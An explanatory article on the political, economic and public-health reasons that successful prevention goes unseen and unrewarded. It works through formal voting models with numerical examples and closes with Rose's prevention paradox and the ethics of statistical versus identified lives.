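# Political and Organizational Incentives Against Investing in Invisible Prevention

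## Why successful prevention is hard to see and to reward

Invisible prevention is work that succeeds when a harmful event does not happen, so outsiders cannot see what it achieved. Disaster planning, vaccination and software maintenance all fit this description to some degree. Researchers in several fields suspect that the people who do or pay for such work get less credit than those who respond to disasters, and that governments and organizations therefore do too little of it. It is hard to test how far this is true, because an uneventful year can also mean that there was never much to prevent.

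In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2010) imagines a legislator who pushes through a law requiring bulletproof cockpit doors, locked throughout the flight, on every airliner. The law takes effect on September 10, 2001, and prevents the September 11 attacks. The doors cost struggling airlines a great deal and complicate the crews' work. Because nobody knows that the law averted a disaster, the legislator gets no statue, and voters, who have seen only the expense and inconvenience, may well turn the legislator out of office. The legislator, who doesn't know either, retires depressed and dies believing the law was useless. After the real attacks, Taleb notes, recognition went to people the public saw on television, including a stock exchange chairman who, by Taleb's account, had only to ring the opening bell.

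Taleb calls the idea of such a law "lunacy", but the danger was imaginable. Mueller and Stewart (2016) point out in *The curse of the Black Swan* that terrorists had seized an airliner in 1994 and were widely believed to have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower.

### Terms

Prevention is any action taken before a harm to make it less likely or less severe. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) divides it into mitigation and preparedness. For a river town, mitigation would mean lasting measures that reduce flood damage, such as a levee or a building code that raises ground floors. Preparedness would mean an evacuation plan, sirens, trained crews and a stock of sandbags. Relief is what the government spends after the flood to help victims and rebuild.

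Other writers define prevention and preparedness differently. UNDRR's *Prevention* (2017), an entry in the United Nations disaster-risk office's terminology, limits the word to measures meant to avoid harm completely, such as embankments that eliminate a flood risk or immunization against a disease. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) uses "preparedness" for nearly all US government spending before a disaster, including flood-control works.

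Preparedness is easier to credit than prevention because people can see more of it. PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* defines preparedness as the knowledge and capacities that let people anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. Much of this is visible when a storm arrives, as residents hear the siren and see the crews, but if a levee holds, they see only an ordinary dry street.

To know what the levee did, one has to know what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. In Taleb's story about cockpit doors, the counterfactual is the actual attacks of September 11, 2001. His readers know about those attacks, but the people in the story don't, because the doors prevented them.

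### Three claims that writers run together

The prevention paradox, described by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, is that a measure with a large benefit for a population may do little for each person who takes part, since most of them would have stayed well anyway. The paradox is about how benefits are spread, so it would hold even if everyone understood the risk perfectly. In the preparedness paradox, people infer from a harmless outcome that the preparation that made it harmless was unnecessary. A third claim, the incentive claim, is that officials and managers invest less in prevention than its benefits would justify because they get no credit for what did not happen.

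Much of the literature calls the preparedness paradox by Rose's term, the "prevention paradox". Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of pandemics*, explain why successful epidemic control is hard to notice. A disease that sends many patients to intensive care can overwhelm hospitals while only a small share of the population has it. Measures that protect the hospitals must therefore keep infections rare, and when infections are rare, almost nobody knows a sick person. If one person in 10,000 is infected and a typical person knows 150 others, about 1.5 percent of people know a case. If one person in twenty has a cold, practically everyone knows a case. Contreras and colleagues use "prevention paradox" for the resulting suspicion that the measures were an overreaction. *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking* likewise uses Rose's term for benefits that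 people undervalue because they are hidden. *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of Israel's 2013 polio campaign, uses the term "paradox of success".

*The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues from the preparedness paradox, which it renames, that if the public mistakes successful prevention for overreaction, politicians will prefer dealing with emergencies to avoiding them. It cites the UK COVID Inquiry, which found that British planning had concentrated on the impact of the disease and not on preventing its spread. This finding is consistent with the argument but does not establish it, because planners who believed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus would have written the same plan regardless of what voters rewarded.

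One of the three claims can hold without the other two, as with seat belts, where only the prevention paradox applies. Any one driver gains very little from buckling up on any one trip, but crashes are still frequent enough that few people conclude roads are safe, and many governments have required belts anyway.

The preparedness paradox can occur on its own. A small town might have houses that would flood every ten years without an embankment. Each household benefits greatly from the embankment, so Rose's observation does not apply. After thirty years without a flood, the residents may still come to think the river is harmless. If a standing levy pays for upkeep, the embankment stays in good repair anyway, and nobody has underinvested. The ozone layer is a real case in which people misjudged the threat after governments had acted, so the misjudgment did not prevent action. Marginal Revolution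 describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an exaggerated prediction. The predicted harm did not occur partly because governments had agreed, in the Montreal Protocol, to cut the substances responsible.

The incentive claim does not depend on the other two. A mayor with two years left in office may choose a clinic that opens next spring over an embankment that will take ten years, even if every voter understands the flood risk and could lose a house. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a model in which fully rational voters know that incumbents spend too little on prevention but reelect them anyway.

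Invisible success does not always lead to underinvestment. Healy and Malhotra note that the US government invested heavily after 2001 in preventing further attacks on passenger jets, and they suspect it may have given airline security too much attention. Officials can get credit for a visible effort even when its result is invisible. Passengers see airport screening every time they fly, even though they cannot see the hijackings it deters.

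### Five reasons why voters might reward relief and not prevention

Healy and Malhotra concluded from US county election returns that voters reward relief spending but not preparedness spending. They offer five possible reasons, which would produce different voting patterns and call for different remedies.

Much relief is private. When the government compensates a farmer for a lost crop, the farmer keeps the whole payment and shares the tax bill with everyone else, whereas the benefits of a levee are spread across a district. If this explains why voters reward relief more than prevention, the timing of the spending should not matter. Voters should reward grants for strengthening their own roofs and be indifferent to collective relief such as debris removal. Evidence from Brazil suggests that a private payment is not enough by itself, and that voters may also need to know which politician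 to credit. *Money Isn't Everything* finds no significant reward for relief aid in mayoral elections there, and attributes this to voters' uncertainty about who is responsible for disasters.

Low visibility is a separate obstacle to rewarding prevention. Journalists cover a rescue after a hurricane and ignore the routine inspection of a pumping station, so voters may never learn that the government spent money on the pumps. If this explains why prevention goes unrewarded, credit should rise with news coverage and project size, and voters who hear about prevention spending should reward it. Attention does seem to affect demand for prevention. Healy and Malhotra cite polls from New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, and by mid-2008 only 2 percent of voters named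 hurricane protection as their top concern. The real decline was probably less steep, because the first poll counted people's top two priorities and the second counted only their top concern.

Delay also makes prevention hard to reward, because the official who starts a levee may be out of office by the time a storm comes. If voters are simply crediting the wrong administration, they should reward projects that begin and end within one term more than projects that run past it, and they should credit older defenses to whoever is in office when those defenses hold.

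Prevention would be hard to reward even if its benefits came quickly and everyone knew about it, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. Someone can know all about a levee, approve of it and watch it hold without knowing how much damage it prevented. Recipients of a relief check, by contrast, can work out how they would have fared without it. If this is the main obstacle, publicizing a project should do little to increase the credit it earns. Credit should increase when people can see a comparison, such as an unprotected town flooding across the river, or when someone produces a believable estimate of the losses avoided.

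The remaining explanation, shortsightedness, could mean two things. Voters with short memories would reward whatever the government did in the months before the election, including prevention. Voters who discount the future heavily would care little about a levee, no matter when the government built it, because most of its benefits lie years away. They might still value clearing the storm drains before the rainy season, because that helps soon. Comparing election-year spending with earlier spending can detect short memories but not discounting.

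Gilens and colleagues observe that most of these reasons explain why the public might not favor prevention. They treat lack of information as the exception, because voters may want prevention and want to reward it without knowing that an incumbent has funded it. Delay and the missing counterfactual are arguably exceptions too, since a person can want floods prevented and still not know whom to credit or how much. If so, the lack of votes for prevention is weak evidence that people do not want it, and officials who publicized what they had done might find more support than they expected.

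### Success or false alarm

Readers of Taleb's story know that the doors would have prevented the attacks, but real voters can't be sure what a precaution prevented. If a legislator imposes an expensive precaution when there is no plot, voters see the same expense, the same inconvenience and no attack. In that case the warning was a false alarm, meaning that the harm would not have occurred even without preventive action, and voters who resent the waste are right.

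When a precaution is taken and no disaster follows, how much an observer should doubt that the danger was real depends on how well the precaution works. If fifty of a hundred equally credible warnings are correct and the precaution always works, all hundred cases end quietly, and the chance that any given danger was real remains one in two. If the precaution stops only half of the real dangers, twenty-five disasters occur and seventy-five cases end quietly. The danger was real in twenty-five of those seventy-five, so an observer of a quiet case should lower the chance from one in two to one in three. Some loss of alarm is therefore reasonable when a precaution is imperfect. The mistake in the preparedness paradox is to lower the chance to zero, which would be right only if the precaution could not have worked at all.

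People also make the opposite mistake. Mueller and Stewart argue that the attacks of 2001 were an aberration, but that Americans took them as a sign of what was coming and kept believing this despite repeated evidence against it. Their complaint is the reverse of Taleb's because, on their reading, the costly response continued even though the threat did not appear. Defenders of the response can reply that it kept the threat away, and the absence of further attacks cannot show which side is right.

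Comparing cases can provide better evidence. Mueller and Stewart compare the September 11 attacks with the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight from Canada, which killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadian citizens. Relative to population, Canada's loss was nearly as large. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation but sent no troops abroad, and the terrorism eventually died down. This is evidence against the idea that only a war could have prevented further attacks after 2001. It is weak evidence about whether security measures such as reinforced cockpit doors mattered, because Canada also tightened airport security, and one country facing a different enemy is weak support for any general conclusion.

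Comparing many similar places gives firmer evidence of whether prevention works. Healy and Malhotra compared US counties over several election cycles and found that greater preparedness spending preceded lower disaster damage. Such comparisons can overstate the benefit, because officials tend to build defenses after an unusually bad flood, and the following years would probably have been milder anyway. When Healy and Malhotra allowed for earlier damage and for relief spending, the estimated effect shrank by about a fifth.

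Comparisons between countries are more likely to mislead. Joi (2022), summarizing a study of 177 countries and territories for the vaccine alliance Gavi, reports that those with good scores on traditional measures of pandemic preparedness were often the hardest hit by COVID-19. The scores may have measured the wrong things, but older populations and more complete death counts in the high-scoring countries could also explain the pattern.

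Where no untreated group exists, investigators can look for evidence of the danger itself, such as attempts to force a locked door, virus in the wastewater of a city with few patients, or faults that engineers found and fixed before any harm occurred, as in the dispute over the Y2K computer-date problem. Near misses, in which luck or a last safeguard prevented serious harm, are similar evidence. A long series of forecasts, each with a probability recorded before the outcome, also shows whether the people giving the warnings tend to exaggerate.

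Even these methods are of limited use for the ozone layer. There is only one atmosphere, so researchers cannot compare it with one that lacked the Montreal Protocol. Any estimate of the skin cancers the treaty prevented has to rest on atmospheric chemistry and on models of what the banned substances would have done.

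## Formal models: why even rational voters may not reward prevention

Economists and political scientists have modeled two kinds of voter ignorance about prevention, and in most of their models voters reason correctly but still fail to reward it. In the first kind, voters don't know whether an official acted. They may know that the river floods, for example, but not whether the mayor had the pumps serviced. In the second, they see the mayor build a flood wall but don't know whether a flood was coming.

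### How much voters can learn from a quiet term

Suppose a crisis has a 4 percent chance of happening in a given term if the incumbent does nothing, and a 1 percent chance if the incumbent takes a precaution. Voters know both figures but cannot see whether the incumbent took the precaution. They believe half of all politicians would, so they initially put the chance that this incumbent did at 50 percent. They would prefer to reelect an incumbent who took it.

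Among 1,000 such incumbents, 5 of the 500 who took the precaution have a crisis, as do 20 of the 500 who did not. The other 975 have a quiet term. The incumbent took the precaution in 495 of the quiet terms, or 50.8 percent, and in 5 of the 25 terms with a crisis, or 20 percent. So a quiet term raises voters' belief that the incumbent took the precaution by less than one percentage point, while a crisis lowers it by 30.

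An incumbent who invests in prevention has a 99 percent chance of ending the term with a standing of 50.8 and a 1 percent chance of ending it with a standing of 20, for an average of 50.46. An incumbent who does nothing has a 96 percent chance of 50.8 and a 4 percent chance of 20, for an average of 49.54. Investing in prevention therefore raises expected standing by about 0.9 points.

The gain depends heavily on how common the crisis is. In each row below, the precaution removes three quarters of the risk.

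| Chance of crisis without and with the precaution | Belief after a quiet term | Belief after a crisis | Expected gain from preventing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 60.0% | 20% | 12.0 points |
| 4% and 1% | 50.8% | 20% | 0.9 points |
| 0.4% and 0.1% | 50.1% | 20% | 0.09 points |

This calculation leaves out how much damage a crisis would do. If the rarest crisis in the table would kill a hundred times as many people as the most common one, the precaution saves the same number of lives on average in both cases, but the incumbent gains 12 points for guarding against the most common crisis and less than a tenth of a point for guarding against the rarest. A better precaution helps the incumbent only a little, since even one that removed the 4 percent risk entirely would be worth about 2 points.

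If voters keep any incumbent who looks at least as good as an untried challenger, an incumbent at 50.8 percent standing wins and one at 20 percent loses. Under that rule, the precaution raises the chance of reelection from 96 to 99 percent. This three-point gain is a bigger incentive than the 0.9-point gain in expected standing, but it also shrinks as the crisis becomes rarer.

### Prevention competes with work that voters can see

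An incentive of one point might be enough if prevention didn't take money and time that the official could use for something else. *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a career-minded policymaker whose ability and actions are both hidden from the principal, which in an election means the voters. The principal sees only the outcome, judges the policymaker's ability from it, and then decides whether to keep the policymaker in office. When the crisis could be catastrophic, the principal would want the policymaker to guard against it, but if the crisis is rare enough, the policymaker instead puts the effort into work that benefits the principal when no crisis comes.

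The earlier numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the incumbent could spend the flood money on schools instead, raising the chance of good exam results from 50 to 60 percent. Voters start with a 50 percent belief that the incumbent helped the schools. Good results raise that belief to 54.5 percent and bad results lower it to 44.4 percent, so the expected gain from helping is about 1 percentage point. Even this weak school program earns the incumbent slightly more than removing three quarters of the risk of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe were ten times rarer, the gain from preventing it would fall to about a tenth, while the gain from the schools would not change.

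Voters who understand this problem still can't correct it. They may expect every official to neglect rare disasters, but they can't tell which officials do more to prevent them. Replacing the incumbent doesn't help either, because the successor has the same incentives.

The result depends on the policymaker's wish to stay in office. An official who also cares about the lives at stake, or fears being remembered for the disaster, has more reason to prevent it the more damage it would do. The model therefore explains the neglect of prevention better for career-minded officials than for officials in general.

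Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had set out the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which is about employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. An employer might pay a bonus for each unit of measured output. If an employee's fatigue depends only on the total amount of work, the employee spends each hour on whichever task pays more at the margin, and works on both only if they pay equally. A task the employer cannot measure earns no bonus, so a bonus on the other task draws time away from it. The paper's best-known example is a teacher who earns more when test scores rise and so spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

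Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage and rely on the employee's willingness to do a reasonable job unprompted. The employer could also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Voters can't easily do either. The mayor runs both the schools and the pumps, and each voter has only one vote to judge both.

Electoral pressure can also favor visible prevention over hidden prevention. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita 2007) distinguishes counterterrorism measures that the public can observe and that stop one tactic from general measures that the public cannot observe. Airport guards would be an example of the first kind, and informants inside a terrorist group an example of the second. Guarding airports partly shifts the danger to other targets, such as trains, while an informant may expose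 a plot against either. Voters can base their support only on what they see, so when the government's priorities differ from theirs, electoral pressure leads it to spend more on visible measures than would be best for society.

The distortion is worse when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, when the government cares less about counterterrorism than voters do, or when it is more eager to keep public resources for itself. Bueno de Mesquita argues that voters can reduce the problem by making reelection more valuable to the government, for instance by demanding less of it in areas other than security. A government could lose office after an attack whichever tactic the terrorists used, so one that values reelection more has more reason to invest in prevention that voters can't see.

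This model predicts that governments will do too much visible prevention, not that they will neglect prevention across the board. This fits the suspicion that American airline security received too much attention after 2001.

Relief is another visible task, but unlike schools, incumbents can provide it only when prevention fails or nobody tried it. Forand (2015), in *Useless Prevention vs. Costly Remediation*, analyzes the choice between the two as a problem of electoral accountability over time. Prevention and relief already interact in the one-term example, where a crisis lowers the incumbent's standing by about 31 points. If a well-run relief effort wins back 20 of them, the net loss is only 11 points, and the expected gain from prevention drops from 0.9 points to 0.3. Voters who reward relief, as Healy and Malhotra found that Americans do, may weaken the incentive to prevent crises even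 while they continue to punish incumbents for them.

### Voters who doubt the politicians' motives

In the models so far, officials neglect prevention because voters cannot see it. That would not explain why voters might punish an official whose prevention spending they can see. In Gailmard and Patty's model, politicians have private information about their own motives. Voters knowingly reelect incumbents who spend too little on prevention and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

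A simple example shows how fully rational people could underinvest in prevention. A town needs a flood wall that is worth building at a cost of $100 million. Most politicians are honest, but some take a cut of construction contracts, and voters cannot tell which are which. Every incumbent, honest or not, spends $60 million, so voters cannot judge honesty from the spending and have no reason to prefer a challenger who would spend the same amount. They reelect the incumbent even though they know the wall is too low.

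Suppose an incumbent proposes the full $100 million. Voters know that a politician who takes a cut of the contracts would gain most from the extra $40 million, and might think the money worth the risk of losing office. If they conclude that the proposal probably came from such a politician, it makes sense to vote the incumbent out. An honest incumbent foresees this and stays at $60 million. This can happen even if nobody is shortsighted and everyone agrees about the height of the next flood.

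This explanation depends on how voters interpret an act they rarely or never see. If they instead thought that only an honest politician would risk unpopularity to build a wall, the same $100 million would win votes. Gailmard and Patty note that their equilibrium is consistent with some of the main findings about voting and disaster prevention, but so are several of the other models. Their model differs in predicting that voters penalize spending on prevention, whereas a model of hidden spending predicts only that voters fail to reward it.

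### Voters who see the precaution but not the danger

The public can see a lockdown or an evacuation but doubts whether it was necessary. Li and Zhou (2020), in *A Model of Crisis Management*, consider a government that knows a threat is severe and a citizen who isn't sure. The government chooses strong or light measures. The citizen sees the choice and the outcome, then approves of whichever choice looks best given what she now believes. If the threat is mild, the outcome is good whatever the government does.

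Suppose the citizen is initially 60 percent sure that the threat is severe. If it is, strong measures produce a good outcome 80 percent of the time and light ones 30 percent of the time. Strong measures also impose a burden equal to 29 percent of the harm a bad outcome would do. They are worth that burden if the threat is severe, because they cut the chance of a bad outcome by 50 percentage points. The citizen supports them only if she thinks the threat is at least 58 percent likely to be severe (0.29 / 0.50 = 0.58), so at 60 percent she does.

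If the strong measures work, the voter's belief that the threat was severe falls, by Bayes' rule, to 0.6 × 0.8 divided by (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4), or 54.5 percent. That is below 58 percent, so she concludes that light measures would have been better. If the strong measures fail, she knows that the threat was severe and approves of them. Strong measures therefore win her approval only when they fail, which happens 20 percent of the time, while light measures win it when they succeed, which happens 30 percent of the time. A government that cares only about approval chooses light measures even though it knows that the threat is severe.

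Li and Zhou call this a "damned-either-way" dilemma. It is mildest when strong measures are nearly certain to work, because the citizen then learns almost nothing about the threat from their success. The dilemma depends on the assumption that she learns nothing from the government's choice, as though she distrusted the government too much to treat a lockdown as a sign that officials knew something. Li and Zhou relax this assumption in an extension and find that their main point still holds except in an extreme case.

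A second country facing the same threat can resolve the dilemma. When the first country contains the threat, people in the second grow more optimistic, and their government finds strong measures harder to justify. If that government takes only weak measures and its country suffers, the first government can use the result to show what would have happened had it done less, which it could not show before. Li and Zhou infer that countries hit early should be more willing to act, that people there may criticize strict measures at first and praise them later, and that countries hit later may do worse despite knowing more.

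*The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) offers one explanation for why citizens and officials disagree about a danger. It shows that two people can start with the same estimate, see the same years pass without a disaster, reason properly and still reach very different estimates. Suppose an engineer and a resident both put the yearly chance of a flood at 10 percent, but the engineer's estimate rests on the equivalent of a hundred years of records and the resident's on ten. After twenty years without a flood, the engineer's estimate has fallen to 10 in 120, or 8.3 percent, and the resident's to 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent. Benoît and Dubra were writing about the people who run plants and the experts who set their safety standards, but the same arithmetic applies to voters and flood engineers.

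In their model of disaster warnings, an elected official receives private information about whether the chance of a disaster is high or low. The information is correct if the official is competent and no better than a guess otherwise. The public hears the official's announcement, sees whether disasters follow, and judges the official's competence by how well the two match.

Suppose an official learns, and is certain, that the yearly chance of a flood is 5 percent rather than 1 percent. Over a four-year term, there is still an 81 percent chance of no flood. If none came, the public would lean toward thinking that the risk was low and that an official who had called it high was a poor judge. The official therefore keeps quiet. At 5 percent a year, a term would have to last about fourteen years for a flood to be more likely than not, and only then would a warning be more likely to help the official's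 reputation than to hurt it. For a threat that can strike at most once in a term, Benoît and Dubra find that no honest equilibrium exists if both the high and the low estimates are below one half.

They apply this to New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. The historical record gave a 2.4 percent chance of a Category 5 hurricane in four years and 4.7 percent in eight, so governments that left the levees weak would probably escape disaster, but the potential damage made this a poor bet. The case fits their main model only loosely, because the official's information is private in that model, whereas experts had warned openly about the levees. It better fits a variant in which the public naively assumes that officials invest the right amount, and so takes low spending as a sign that the risk is small.

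Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, find that more sophisticated voters get worse prevention. In their model, a competent incumbent knows the true chance of disaster, an incompetent one knows only the average, and either can prevent the disaster at a cost. Voters see whether the incumbent acted, and sometimes they also learn whether the disaster would have come, as when a floodgate holds back most of the water but lets a harmless amount through.

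Fishman and Klunover's "backward-looking" voters ask only whether the policy now looks right. An incumbent who does nothing loses if the disaster comes, which has probability p. One who acts loses only if there was no danger and voters find that out. If y is the chance that they never find out, acting loses with probability (1 − p)(1 − y), so it is the safer choice when p is greater than (1 − y)/(2 − y). The incumbent therefore ignores dangers with a probability below 50 percent if voters always find out, and below 33 percent if they find out half the time. If voters never find out, the incumbent acts against any danger.

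"Forward-looking" voters also use the decision to judge the incumbent's competence, which makes things worse. An incompetent incumbent, who knows only the average danger, would make the same choice every time. Suppose that choice is to act. If competent incumbents acted only when the danger was high, acting would be a sign of incompetence, voters would vote out anyone who acted, and nobody would act. The reverse holds if incompetent incumbents never act. The only stable outcomes are that everyone always acts or nobody ever does, and in both, competent politicians ignore what they know. Voters are better off on average if they look only backward.

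This result concerns wasted expertise more than neglect, since in one of the two outcomes the incumbent always acts. When the backward-looking voters learn that no disaster was coming, they treat the precaution as a mistake, even if the danger had looked serious when the incumbent acted. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and voters without it would give incumbents more reason to act.

### What disclosure would do

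None of these models requires voters to forget quickly or care little about the future. Fishman and Klunover's backward-looking voters and Benoît and Dubra's naive public come closest, but neither paper's case against elections depends on them alone. Voters may still often be shortsighted, but their failure to reward prevention does not prove that they are.

The models do differ over what it would help voters to know.

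| Model | What voters cannot see | What disclosure would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and Van Weelden | The official's ability and actions | Proof of the precaution would help |
| Bueno de Mesquita | General security work | It would help, but could also inform attackers |
| Gailmard and Patty | Politicians' motives | Spending totals would not help; evidence of honest motives could |
| Li and Zhou | How severe the threat was | Evidence of severity would help, such as another country's failure |
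| Benoît and Dubra | The official's information about the risk | Forecasts from someone who is not seeking reelection would help |
| Fishman and Klunover | The true danger and the incumbent's competence | Revealing the danger afterward could discourage action against unlikely disasters |

When voters can't see whether an incumbent took a precaution, even poor evidence about it is more useful than waiting for a crisis. In the earlier example of the 4 percent crisis, an auditor might report whether the incumbent took the precaution but be right only 60 percent of the time. A favorable report would raise voters' estimate of the chance that the incumbent took it from 50 to 60 percent, and an unfavorable one would lower it to 40. An incumbent who took the precaution would get a favorable report 60 percent of the time instead of 40, which would raise voters' estimate by an average of 4 points.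 That is more than four times the gain the incumbent could expect from the record of crises.

The same auditor would help little in the town with the flood wall, because voters there already know what the incumbent spent. They need to know who got the contracts and whether the price was fair, so open bidding might do more to win support for the wall than a publicity campaign would.

In Fishman and Klunover's model, the best amount of disclosure may be close to none. If the average probability of disaster is 4 percent, voters want the incumbent to act whenever the probability is higher than that. A competent incumbent facing backward-looking voters will do so only if the truth stays hidden about 96 percent of the time. More disclosure leads incumbents to neglect dangers that voters want prevented, while less leads them to act against trivial ones. This problem could be avoided by telling voters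 the probability beforehand and persuading them to judge the incumbent by it, but they would have to give up the backward-looking rule.

### Predictions that data could test

Almost every model here is compatible with an election in which prevention earns no votes, so that finding cannot choose between them. Other observations could:

- If Fox and Van Weelden are right, governments should neglect rare disasters more than common ones that do the same damage on average. A government facing yearly floods and a once-in-two-centuries earthquake should underspend more on the earthquake.
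- Bueno de Mesquita's model implies that electoral pressure pushes money toward visible security. Officials who cannot run again should favor it less, provided they still care about security at all.
- If voters suspect politicians' motives, telling them about a hidden precaution should do little for the incumbent or even cost votes, most of all among people who distrust politicians. Low visibility alone would predict a gain.
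- Li and Zhou's model predicts that approval of a government's strict measures will rise after a neighboring country acts lightly and suffers, even if nothing has changed at home.
- Benoît and Dubra's officials should warn more freely when their terms are long or the threat is frequent. Forecasters who never face voters should warn more often than politicians who have the same information.

Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret. People may neglect earthquakes because they underestimate them, and officials in their last term may simply work less.

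Votes after a disaster are an especially poor test of whether voters are rational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) presents a model in which droughts and floods change election results even though voters are rational and blame nobody for the weather. A flood lets voters see how the incumbent handles one, and what they see can change their votes. Votes against incumbents after such disasters are therefore not enough to show poor judgment, although researchers have often interpreted them that way. To find out whether voters value prevention, researchers need to compare people who learn of it with people who do not, under the same weather.

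## The prevention paradox in public health

In most of the models above, voters fail to reward prevention because they lack some information. The prevention paradox would remain even if they had all of it, because it comes from how thinly the benefits are spread. Geoffrey Rose, who studied heart disease in Britain, set out the argument in papers published in 1981 and 1985.

### Why most cases can come from people at lower risk

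Rose compared two ways of preventing disease. In a high-risk strategy, doctors find the people most likely to fall ill and treat them, for example by screening for high blood pressure and prescribing pills. A population strategy lowers everyone's risk a little, for example by reducing the salt in processed food.

The table uses invented figures for heart attacks over ten years in a town of 100,000. The high-risk strategy halves the risk for people in the top group and does nothing for the rest. The population strategy cuts everyone's risk by a fifth.

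| Risk group | People | Risk over ten years | Heart attacks expected | Prevented by high-risk strategy | Prevented by population strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50,000 | 0.5% | 250 | 0 | 50 |
| Moderate | 45,000 | 2% | 900 | 0 | 180 |
| High | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 250 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1.65% | 1,650 | 250 | 330 |

People in the high-risk group are far more likely than anyone else to have a heart attack, but they are so few that 70 percent of the heart attacks happen to other people. The population strategy therefore prevents more heart attacks, even though it helps each high-risk person much less. If it cut risk by a tenth instead of a fifth, however, it would prevent only 165 heart attacks, and the high-risk strategy would prevent more.

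Rose found the same pattern in data on Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over had at least 18 times the risk of mothers under 30, but they had only 1 percent of all births and 13 percent of the affected babies, while mothers under 30 had 51 percent of the affected babies. These figures show where cases arise, but they don't show that anything could have lowered the risk for all mothers. For blood pressure, however, Rose estimated that lowering the whole population's pressure by 10 millimeters of mercury would cut the deaths attributable to it by about 30 percent.

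Screening also predicts poorly who will fall ill. In a British heart disease trial that Rose cited, 2 percent of the men had both known risk factors and signs of a poor blood supply to the heart. This group suffered 12 percent of the heart attacks over the next five years, but 78 percent of the men in it had no heart attack in that time.

Another of Rose's arguments for the population strategy was that comparing individuals can hide the main cause of a disease. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* uses smoking as an example. If everyone had smoked the same amount, smoking could not explain why one person got lung cancer and another did not. Researchers would have to compare that population with one that smoked less.

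### What this does to motivation

In the example town, the population strategy prevents a heart attack in about one resident in 300. The other 99,670 eat less salt for ten years and either have a heart attack anyway or would never have had one. Rose placed immunization, seat belts and changes in diet in the same category.

Even people who benefit from prevention can't tell that they did. Marmot reports that 95 percent of the lung cancer deaths in a study of British civil servants were among smokers, yet most smokers do not die of the disease. A smoker who quits and never gets lung cancer therefore cannot know whether quitting prevented it.

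Rose thought people act mostly for large and immediate rewards, so a slightly better chance of good health next year would do little to motivate them. Doctors also had weak incentives. Many who began advising patients to stop smoking became discouraged when only 5 or 10 percent quit, and preventive medicine brings few grateful patients because success means that nothing happens. Fineberg (2013), in *The Paradox of Disease Prevention*, adds that prevention lacks drama, that its benefits often go to someone other than the payer, and that people come to accept avoidable harm as normal.

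High-risk strategies win support more easily. Rose and colleagues screened about 20,000 London civil servants, picked out some 1,500 smokers who had other signs of high risk, and counseled a random half of them. Rose called the results excellent and attributed them to the men knowing they had a special reason to quit. The trial shows that counseling helped such men, but not that being singled out was the reason, because the comparison group was also at high risk. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) describes an "individualising pull" in prevention, which comes from the appeal of helping those who seem most likely to benefit.

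In the prevention paradox, people can lack motivation even when they believe the danger is real, whereas in the preparedness paradox they think it is unreal. The example town still has 1,320 heart attacks after the population strategy has worked, so residents have plenty of evidence that heart disease kills. Their motivation is also weak from the first day, before there is any success they could mistake for a sign that the danger was unreal.

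A government can get around weak motivation by changing what people are exposed to instead of asking them to change their habits. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* (2010) cites Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats, Finland's halving of the salt in processed foods, and the promotion of smoke-free public spaces in Scotland, Ireland and Italy. Rose expected that once not smoking became normal, individuals would need much less persuading. These examples show that the paradox does not always stop governments from acting, although they can't show how many other worthwhile measures no one sponsored.

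### Whether a tiny benefit is a reason against a measure

A patient with kidney failure who will die without dialysis is what philosophers call an identified life. The people a cholesterol drug will save are statistical lives, because nobody will ever know who they were. Health services often pay more to save an identified life than a statistical one, and the ethicist Tony Hope asked whether they should.

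Hope thought the best defense of the practice was that prevention does so little for each person. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, quantifies this defense. An average car trip in the United States carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death, and people accept that risk to buy a cupcake, so they could surely accept it to save someone who is dying. But if 300 million people each give up a one-in-ten-million reduction in risk, about 30 more of them die.

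Hope rejected the defense with a story about a trapped miner. Each rescuer has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in a party of 100 and a one-in-10,000 chance in a party of 100,000, so every volunteer would prefer the larger party. But the larger party can expect to lose ten rescuers to save one miner, while the smaller would probably lose none. Hope concluded that a health service does something similar when it spends more per year of life gained on dialysis than on cholesterol drugs.

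Kelleher agrees with Hope about prevention but finds two gaps in the rescue analogy. Joining a rescue party increases a person's risk, whereas a health service that does not pay for a cholesterol drug leaves the person's risk unchanged. Many people could also lower their cholesterol through diet and exercise, while rescuers have no comparable way to reduce their risk. Kelleher gives this second difference little weight because some of the patients who now need rescue could have done the same earlier, and it is hard to persuade people to make an effort for a tiny reduction in risk.

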